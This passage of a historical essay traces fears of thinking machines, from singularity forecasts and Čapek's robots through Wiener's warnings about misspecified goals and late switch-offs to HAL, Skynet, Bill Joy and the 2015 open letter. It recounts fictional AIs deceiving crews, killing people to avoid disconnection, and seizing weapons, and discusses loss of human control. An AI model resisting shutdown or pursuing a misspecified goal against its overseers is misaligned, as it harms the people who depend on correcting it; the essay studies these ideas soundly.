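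Chalmers listed cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible results of a singularity, alongside the end of the human race. He thought people might still influence the outcome, which put him between Kurzweil's confidence and Yudkowsky's later despair.

### Is the singularity a secular apocalypse?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had restated Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world in technical language. Ancient apocalyptic writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. In Geraci's reading, the singularity takes the place of God's intervention, and an uploaded mind in a durable machine takes the place of the purified body. He also thought such promises helped roboticists win prestige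 and funding.

Several articles in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, compared these ideas to religious belief. In 2012 Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil's singularity to the Rapture, the belief of many American evangelicals that Christ will suddenly take believers up from the Earth. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson described transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology, as a secularist faith. Beth Singler, who did fieldwork among transhumanists and people concerned with superintelligence, wrote in 2019 about both hope and despair. Because an apocalypse has victims as well as survivors, her work extends the comparison to people who fear the singularity.

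These scholars can point to religious language in the original texts. Good, an atheist, expected humanity to build a "deus ex machina", a god from a machine, "in his own image". Vinge wrote of "benevolent gods" and ended his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as mind that has grown beyond human comprehension.

A belief's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. Predictions of nuclear war also resemble religious accounts of the end of the world, but nuclear weapons are still dangerous. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on factors such as the returns to research, which the comparison with religion does not address. The idea of the singularity also differs from religion because it has no divine judge and promises no reward for believing in it, and anyone who rejects one of Chalmers's premises can give reasons for doing so.

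The resemblance is more useful as a reason to look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, cowrote a health book about living long enough to live forever. A forecaster who wants to escape death may be tempted to set the date within his own lifetime. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of AI and found no sign that forecasters generally did so. They were suspicious of the predictions for a different reason, which was that over a third put AI between 15 and 25 years away, no matter when they were made.

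### Forecasts and results

Vinge gave his dates after the writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been predicting superhuman intelligence "in thirty years" for three decades. To avoid doing the same, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract of the same paper, he predicted more boldly that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month of GPT-4 and the pause letter.

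| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Missed; in 1998 he changed the date to 2040 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | About four years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Missed; he had withdrawn the forecast |
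| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | About three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts seem more plausible in 2026 than they did in 2010, when Chalmers, for one, expected a longer wait. AI is now superhuman at some intellectual tasks, as computers have been at arithmetic for decades, but it has not met Vinge's standard.

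Whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 comes true depends partly on how hard the Turing test is. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a much stricter version, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. A machine that imitates human conversation well could pass even that test and still lack some other human abilities.

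His hardware forecast was too optimistic. In 1999 he expected that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A $699 graphics card released in 2020 could do about 30,000 billion ordinary calculations a second, several hundred times fewer. The gap is smaller for the simpler arithmetic that AI models often use, and estimates of the brain's power vary widely. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

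Both men were also partly wrong about the route. Vinge expected enhancing human intelligence to be easier than building pure AI, and proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Such teams competed from 1998 and for some years beat computers playing alone, but the programs improved until a human partner added little. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence largely by studying the brain in detail, but the breakthroughs came from training loosely brain-like networks on vast amounts of data. Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide because he thought software was the main obstacle. He was right that faster computers were not enough, but the successful methods needed so much computing power that the hardware trend mattered more than he expected.

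Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complicated machines. Nothing would "wake up", and the world would enjoy a golden age without further progress. Processor clock speeds did level off at about that time, but manufacturers kept adding transistors and designed chips to run more calculations in parallel.

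By October 2026 some people in the AI industry thought the singularity had begun. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of its "foothills". Clark's date is 19 years earlier than Kurzweil's. By Vinge's definition the singularity has not happened, because no machine yet exceeds human intelligence in general and people can still describe what is going on.

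## What did people fear from robots and electronic brains between 1920 and 1970?

Few people before 1970 had heard of an intelligence explosion. The public learned about dangerous machines from plays, newspapers and films. Press attention to robots rose in the 1920s and 1930s, and attention to computers rose between 1946 and the mid-1960s. In both periods writers imagined machines taking over the world, but politicians and unions argued mainly about job losses.

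### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it in January 1921. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers in an island factory. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The factory makes the robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and they look like people.

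Domin, the general manager, promises that robots will make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. A visitor named Helena, who wants to free the robots, persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more like people. Ten years later, robots do most of the world's work, governments use them as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do. But the robots cannot reproduce, and Helena has burned the only instructions for making more. At the end of the play, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

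Čapek's robots do not become more intelligent than their makers, and they cannot work out how they were made. They win because there are so many of them and people have come to depend on them. The play is closer to Samuel Butler's worry about dependence than to I. J. Good's later argument about machines that design better machines.

*R.U.R.* was an international success. The New York production opened in October 1922 and ran for 184 performances. After the 1923 London production, the writers George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton discussed the play at a public debate. Čapek complained that the debaters had talked about the robots, when he was more interested in the people. By 1935 he was tired of seeing robots portrayed as metal men, and he disclaimed all responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or ever rebel.

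### Mechanical men and the Depression

Newspapers soon used "robot" for almost any machine that seemed to act by itself. In 1927 the American company Westinghouse presented Televox, a device that worked switches at distant electrical substations when it received certain sounds by telephone. Its engineer mounted it on a cardboard figure of a man, and the press described it as a mechanical servant. In 1928 an aluminium robot called Eric, with "R.U.R." on its chest, opened a model engineering exhibition in London. Most of these stories were entertainment. The most frightening was a 1932 report that a robot called Alpha had shot its inventor, Harry May. Even that story probably grew out of an accident in which May's pistol went off and burned his hand.

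The worry about jobs was more serious. When sound films put cinema orchestras out of work, the American Federation of Musicians paid for newspaper advertisements that showed recorded music as a robot. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. Two years later the engineer Howard Scott and his Technocracy movement won enormous publicity by claiming that machines had made the existing economic system unworkable. The publicity did not last long. Early in 1933 reporters questioned Scott's qualifications, and Columbia University, which had housed his research, cut its ties with him.

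Machines were a poor explanation for the Depression. American unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, while companies bought far less new machinery. Yet the explanation lasted for most of the decade. In January 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt still told Congress that the country had to find jobs faster than inventions took them away. The argument faded when the war created more jobs than workers, and by 1943 unemployment was below 2%.

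Nobody measured how many people were afraid of robots in these years. The newspapers show that robots were a popular subject and that many people blamed machines for unemployment, but they are weak evidence that the public expected anything like the revolt in Čapek's play.

### The electronic brain

The second wave began in February 1946, when the United States Army and the University of Pennsylvania presented ENIAC, a computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes that could do 5,000 additions a second. It was built to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The staff had to set up each new problem by hand with cables and switches, which could take days, but newspapers soon called it an "electronic brain". Lord Mountbatten used similar language in a speech in London that autumn. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had worked with ENIAC, objected in a letter to The Times that such machines did only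 what their operators told them to.

Some experts themselves compared computers to brains. Edmund Berkeley, an insurance actuary who had helped found the main American society for computing, called his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He argued that a machine can calculate, draw conclusions and choose, and can therefore think. By this definition a machine can think without feelings or awareness, though the title did not make that clear. Berkeley also discussed *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* in a chapter on how society might control the new machines.

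The most prominent warnings came from Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the study of control and communication in machines and living things. An old newspaper report on the blog Afflictor quotes his rough estimate that robot factories would become established within 10 or 20 years, or sooner if there was a war with Russia. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener expected an "abrupt and final" end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He also wrote to warn Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, in 1949.

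The New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the machine age that year but never printed it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted in the second draft that machines would do what people asked them to do, not what people ought to ask them to do. He developed this remark into his best-known argument about control.

### Could people stop a machine in time?

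Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May of that year, by attacking the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people concluded from this that they could always interfere with a machine and change its course. Wiener thought this was a dangerous mistake.

1. People have to give the machine a purpose, and the purpose they state may only roughly match what they want.
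2. A machine that learns can find ways of serving that purpose which its designers did not foresee.
3. It may work so fast that people understand what it has done only afterwards.
4. People may therefore be able to switch the machine off, but not know in time that they should.
5. If so, they had better be sure that the purpose is right before they start.

Wiener compared the problem in step 4 to locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease. The patient's muscles may work perfectly, but they send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. Similarly, an off switch is useless to someone who does not know anything is wrong.

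The evidence for step 2 came from programs that played checkers. Such a program scores each position by multiplying features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, by weights and adding up the results. Between games it adjusts the weights based on its record of wins and losses. Suppose that a captured piece is worth 5 points and each extra available move is worth 1. The program will capture a piece rather than gain two extra moves. If experience then raises the value of an extra move to 3 points, the program will choose the two moves, which are now worth 6. It is still following its instructions, but nobody told it to make that choice. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play these programs were clearly better than the people who had written them.

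For step 1, Wiener took several examples from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to practise on war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win in the game but destroyed the country.

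Another of Wiener's examples is weaker. He wrote that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt because of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The purpose is certainly wrong, but the owner could notice the unsold stock during those six months and stop production. Wiener's argument depends on both a bad purpose and some reason why people can't correct it in time, and in 1960 that combination was much more plausible in a missile system than in a factory.

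### Where did Samuel and Wiener disagree?

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has supplied. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

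Much of this misses Wiener's point. His genies and brooms do harm by carrying out orders literally, so his argument doesn't require a machine to have a will. In an earlier paper he had written that the danger from machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. Samuel (1981), commenting on that paper, agreed that this was still true, then accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of blaming the computer for human failings. That may be a fair complaint about blame, but it doesn't make the failings less dangerous.

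Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether human understanding would keep up with the machines. Samuel told Fortune, in Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), that he expected programs that would change their own rules, and even programs that would instruct one machine to design a more powerful one, which is the step on which Good's argument depends. But he insisted that people would stay in control, because they would first have to show the machines how to proceed, and that would require a still deeper understanding. Wiener thought that a machine could act on its conclusions long before anyone understood how it had reached them.

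Samuel's own program supports Wiener here, because it shows that a person can understand how a machine learns without knowing what it will do next. Samuel knew exactly how the program learned, yet it consistently beat him. He said it won only through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. But Wiener was worried about this very difference in speed.

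Samuel had the better case about the immediate danger. The learning machines of 1960 played board games or recognised letters, and Wiener had no example of one that had caused a disaster. Samuel wrote in 1981 that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He also thought that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world. Even a simple factory job requires good vision, so the automatic factory came much more slowly than Wiener had expected. (Samuel's employer sold computers and had a commercial reason to reassure people, though this has no bearing on whether he was right.)

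### Leaving decisions to the computer

Burck divided the fears of 1964 into mass unemployment, a humiliating loss of status to more intelligent machines, and the surrender of important decisions to computers. The last could happen even if computers never became more intelligent than people. Burck cited David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, who had argued in Science that a computer's neat, quick answers tempt people to skip value judgments. For example, planners might let a computer choose the route of a new highway from physical measurements alone and forget to ask whether the road would be ugly.

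The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He was worried because a person usually has many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem it has been set, which is fine in engineering but dangerous in moral or military decisions.

Burck replied that such warnings relied on supposition rather than experience, and that a company that let a computer do all its thinking would lose business to cleverer rivals. His answer is fairly convincing for companies but less reassuring for armies, where a mistake may be irreversible. He did note that military experts were already studying the problem of speed.

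### The automation scare

Politicians gave unemployment far more attention. A recession in 1960 and 1961 pushed the American unemployment rate to about 7%, and it stayed above 5% well into the recovery. In February 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation replaced workers.

Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), "expansionists" blamed weak demand, and "structuralists" blamed automation. The difference mattered because a tax cut would create jobs if people were buying too little, but it would not help workers whose skills no employer needed. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Reuther preferred a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason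 to replace people with machines.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) made the boldest structuralist argument in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington, argued that cybernation was breaking the link between work and income.

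1. Machines can produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.
2. Most people can buy goods only because they earn wages.
3. As machines replace workers, fewer people can afford what the machines produce.
4. Unsold goods then cost other workers their jobs.
5. Society should therefore give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they work.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wanted the government to encourage cybernation, or automation controlled by computers, and plan for it. The plan called for training 100,000 extra teachers, spending at least $2 billion on public works, and building up to a million low-cost homes each year. The government would also use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of change and limit hardship. The committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, about twice the official figure, because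 the official count left out people who had given up looking.

The memorandum was famous for a while. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* counted more than 500 newspapers and magazines that discussed it within about a year. Many journalists were unimpressed. Life (1964) called its authors "far-out thinkers", and Burck dismissed them as an offbeat group.

### Was automation destroying jobs?

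The case for an unprecedented change relied heavily on productivity. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, pointed out that output per hour of work grew by 2.4% a year between 1909 and 1962, but by 3.6% a year between 1960 and 1963. If the faster rate lasted, output per hour would double in about 20 years instead of about 29. But three years are a short period, and these three included the recovery from a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly because companies put underused workers and machines back to work.

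Sceptics also doubted that computers could do most jobs. A writer in The New York Review of Books cited a Department of Labor study of the country's 36 largest industries, which accounted for almost half of civilian employment. The department saw no likelihood that 16 of them would use computers in the next decade, and expected 6 others to use them only in their offices. Computers might control production in the remaining 14, but 8 of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised.

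The government tried the expansionist remedy first, with a large tax cut that became law in February 1964. Johnson called it one of the weapons against "the threat of automation". Unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 4.5% in 1965 and 3.8% in 1966.

The committee's own figures help explain why. It had calculated that national output needed to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40 billion to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, or $100 billion to $120 billion in all over two years. Output grew by about $105 billion between 1963 and 1965, in the prices of the time. The committee had therefore estimated the required demand fairly well, but was wrong to think that demand could not keep up.

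This is strong evidence against the claim that automation had already made mass unemployment unavoidable, but it doesn't show that automation was harmless. The Vietnam War also raised demand and took young men out of the labour market, and the committee had warned that military spending was hiding the problem. Black unemployment, which the committee had stressed, was still about twice the white rate at the end of the decade.

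On 9 March, in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) proposed a commission to study the question. The committee sent him its memorandum almost two weeks later, so the commission was not a reply to it. In August he signed the law that created the commission. Mitchell explains in *Automation and full employment* that the commission was a response to the worry left by the recession, and that the government's stimulus took effect before the commissioners had reported.

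The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published its conclusions in 1966 in *Technology and the American Economy*. One member, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made them. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes the commissioners' central claim that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They believed that automation could badly hurt individual workers, but that the government could keep total employment high by maintaining demand. They also recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could find no others, so they shared some of the committee's remedies without accepting its diagnosis.

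By then little alarm remained. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* adds that when the economy weakened again in the 1970s and 1980s, the public mostly blamed Japanese imports.

### Lee's survey of 1963

The best measure of what Americans thought about computers themselves comes from Robert S. Lee's *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). In 1963, near the height of the automation scare, interviewers asked about 3,000 adults across the United States whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers. Lee then used factor analysis to find which answers tended to go together.

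He found two separate beliefs. One was that the computer is a useful tool that helps people in science, industry and space travel. The other was that it is an awesome thinking machine that can think as people do, may outdo them and is rather frightening. The strengths of the two beliefs were only weakly related, so the same person could welcome computers at work and be uneasy about them as thinking machines.

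Later summaries sometimes omit this point. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about Australian opinion, describes Lee's respondents as seeing computers "either" as beneficial tools or as awesome thinking machines. If half the population held each belief and the two were unrelated, a quarter would hold both and a quarter would hold neither.

People who agree with almost any statement would have agreed with both kinds, which makes the two beliefs look more compatible than they were. People who were more enthusiastic about the tool may in fact have been slightly less in awe of the thinking machine. The survey also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the unease had grown since ENIAC, and there was little other research to compare it with. Wagman (1983) still complained, in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, that writing on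 the subject was mainly polemical and rarely measured anything.

In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, looked for the origin of the second belief by examining how American newspapers and magazines had described early computers. She found that they exaggerated the machines' abilities and often compared them to brains. She thought this coverage probably made people slower to accept computers at work and led them to expect easy solutions to difficult social problems.

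The explanation is plausible, because most Americans in 1963 had never used a computer and had to rely on what they read or saw, though no study of press coverage could prove it. Besides journalists, Berkeley and Wiener had encouraged the image, and science-fiction writers had been telling stories for decades about machines that turn on their makers.

### HAL

By the time the automation scare ended, some researchers were making bolder claims about thinking machines. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. He joked that in ten years computers would not even keep people as pets.

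Minsky and Good both advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The film gave the fear of thinking machines its most lasting image in HAL 9000, a computer with a glowing red lens and a calm, polite voice that runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. When HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, they secretly agree to disconnect it if it is wrong. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through a window and begins to kill the crew.

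HAL resembles Wiener's machine more than Čapek's robots, because it has no wish to be free. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL breaks down because it has conflicting orders to give the crew accurate information and to hide the real purpose of the voyage from them. The surviving astronaut switches HAL off, but only after it has killed the other four.

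## What did people fear from AI between 1980 and 2022?

Films about dangerous computers were common after *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but for decades hardly any pollsters asked the public about the subject. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published since 2011. More than half appeared in 2023 or 2024, and almost none dealt with AGI. For the years before 2015, the best evidence is mostly newspaper coverage and politicians' actions, so it is easy to mistake commentators' fears for the public's.

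### WarGames, The Terminator and Deep Blue

In *WarGames*, released in the United States in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war and tries to launch the country's missiles. It stops only after learning from tic-tac-toe, and then from simulated wars, that nobody can win. The plot resembles Norbert Wiener's example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games.

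President Ronald Reagan saw the film that weekend and asked his top general whether someone could really break into such computers. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, and Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime. Both targeted hackers and did not address machines that might start a war by themselves.

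In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet becomes aware of itself, decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to destroy them. The film drew on the intense fear of nuclear war at the time. American computer warning systems had already reported Soviet attacks that were not happening, in 1979 because of a training tape and in 1980 because of a faulty chip.

The AI on sale was far less frightening. Companies were spending heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed outside their narrow subject, and the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Fast and Horvitz found that complaints about AI's slow progress were more common in the New York Times in the past than in recent years. They also found that space weapons were among the subjects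 most closely linked with AI in the late 1980s, when Reagan wanted to build a missile shield. In the 1987 survey, 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, so distrust was common, but the survey doesn't show what harm people had in mind.

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Newsweek had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". The headline reflected the fear of losing status to cleverer machines, which Burck had described in 1964. That fear doesn't seem to have spread far beyond commentators and chess players, and AI remained a minor subject in the New York Times for another twelve years. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess, and IBM soon retired it.

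### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written software that much of the internet relied on. He began to fear intelligent robots in 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would be suicide. Joy found the passage persuasive, then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

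In the Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules) could make people extinct.

1. By 2030, computers will probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is enough for intelligent robots.
2. Such robots could make copies of themselves, as engineered organisms and tiny nanotechnological machines could too.
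3. A bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself can get out of control after a single accident or attack.
4. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. The new technologies will require mainly knowledge, so small groups could misuse them.
5. Defences would come too late, or be as dangerous as the threats themselves.
6. People should therefore stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which Joy called relinquishment.

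In Joy's argument, unlike I. J. Good's, the main danger is self-replication, which doesn't require great intelligence, as viruses show. Step 1 of the argument is the weakest when applied to AI. A millionfold gain in 30 years means doubling computing power every 18 months, which was a reasonable forecast in 2000. But powerful hardware doesn't think without suitable software, and Joy wrote that software was fragile and that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

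Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, let alone copy themselves. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called him shortsighted and said machines were already getting smarter. Kurzweil nevertheless agreed with Dertouzos that relinquishment was the wrong response, and he shared Joy's concern about self-replication.

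Brown and Duguid, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compared Joy with the forecasters of the 1950s. Enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, pessimists had expected nuclear war, and both were wrong. In another version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that self-replication was a serious problem but accused technological prophets of "tunnel vision" for ignoring how society redirects technology. Their argument is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts but a weaker reason to relax, since society avoided nuclear war partly because people feared it and negotiated limits.

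Joy's call for relinquishment drew the harshest criticism. The transhumanist philosopher Max More called it unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) and accused Joy of ignoring earlier work. Joy's best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking on thousands of companies with commercial secrets would be even harder.

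The essay drew a lot of attention from people interested in technology. Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), described an "overwhelming outpouring" from readers, and Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, mentioned "a lot of buzz" and an interview on CNN. But Wired's readers were hardly typical of the public, and this evidence doesn't show that many other people were afraid. Congress took some notice. In 2003 it passed a law that increased funding for nanotechnology, the opposite of relinquishment, but also ordered a safety study that was to consider self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

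### The Asilomar meeting of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. The terms of reference AAAI published for the panel mentioned public anxiety and films about loss of control as reasons for the study. The 25 people listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng, who later became a well-known critic of such fears. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

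*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. It was more concerned about privacy, legal liability for machines' mistakes, and criminals using AI to study their victims. The biologists of 1975 had met during a halt to some experiments because their field was moving fast, whereas the AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

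The panellists still wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", partly so that researchers could judge how likely one was. That request is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public, since the panel had concluded that an explosion was unlikely before anyone had done that work.

The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared on the front page in July, before the interim report. It opened with a robot that could recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody could stop and military drones, then described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" and were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. A photograph of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the article reported that the researchers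 generally discounted the possibility of centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about crime, jobs and robots that could kill without human orders. These were the main findings, but the headline and opening gave nearly the opposite impression. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2009) that the article read a bit like a bad science-fiction story. He added that one panellist he knew, David McAllester, expected a singularity eventually and thought it could come within a couple of decades.

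The article also affects how much weight to give the trend in press coverage. Fast and Horvitz quote its sentence about the "impressed and alarmed" scientists to illustrate the growing fear of losing control of AI, although the meeting it described largely dismissed that fear. They also point out that AI coverage began to rise steeply after the article, but they do not claim that the article caused the rise.

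Horvitz and Selman believed that public concern was growing, but they cited no poll. Their main evidence was a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity, so their account is better evidence that researchers worried about public fear than that the public was afraid.

### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later said in *Intelligence Explosion* that researchers in 2009 generally felt AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of them felt differently. Computers had begun to recognise images and speech using neural networks. The main ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, but they had needed far more data and computing power to work, and many researchers had given up on them.

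Most of the warnings that reached the public came from outside the field. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last. In December the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech software, which used a simple form of AI. He answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", repeating Good's argument that it could redesign itself ever faster while people evolved slowly.

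Elon Musk had recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that August, in a tweet describing AI as potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book, a dense work of philosophy, became a bestseller. In October Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

Reviewers were more divided. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity and assumed that a large amount of it would bring almost unlimited power. Davis also thought it would be fairly easy to give a superintelligence acceptable morals by telling it to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Such a machine would certainly understand the instruction, but Bostrom's concern was whether its makers could give it the goal of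 following it.

The press often reported a different fear from the one in Bostrom's book. In the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) wrote that Musk, Hawking and Gates were alarmed about "self-aware machines out to do harm". Bostrom's argument requires neither self-awareness nor malice, and Hawking said later that year that the real risk was competence. Readers may well have shared the confusion. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) concluded from surveys around the world that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to imagine AI as humanlike.

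### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published its first open letter on AI in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter was hopeful and mentioned an end to disease and poverty as possible benefits. It called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document suggested research topics, such as proving that a program meets its specification and keeping a system under human control. A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

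| | Letter of January 2015 | Pause letter of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | More research on safe and useful AI | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Timing | No deadline | Immediately, for at least six months |
| Governments | No demand | A moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly |
| Heads of leading laboratories | DeepMind's founders signed | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
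| Yann LeCun | Signed | Did not sign |

The first letter called for more research, so researchers gave up nothing by signing it, and it could even bring them grants. The institute's second letter, in July 2015, was closer to the pause letter because it called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Selman thought that researchers could agree to ban such weapons, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because ordinary self-driving cars use the same methods.

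### Overpopulation on Mars

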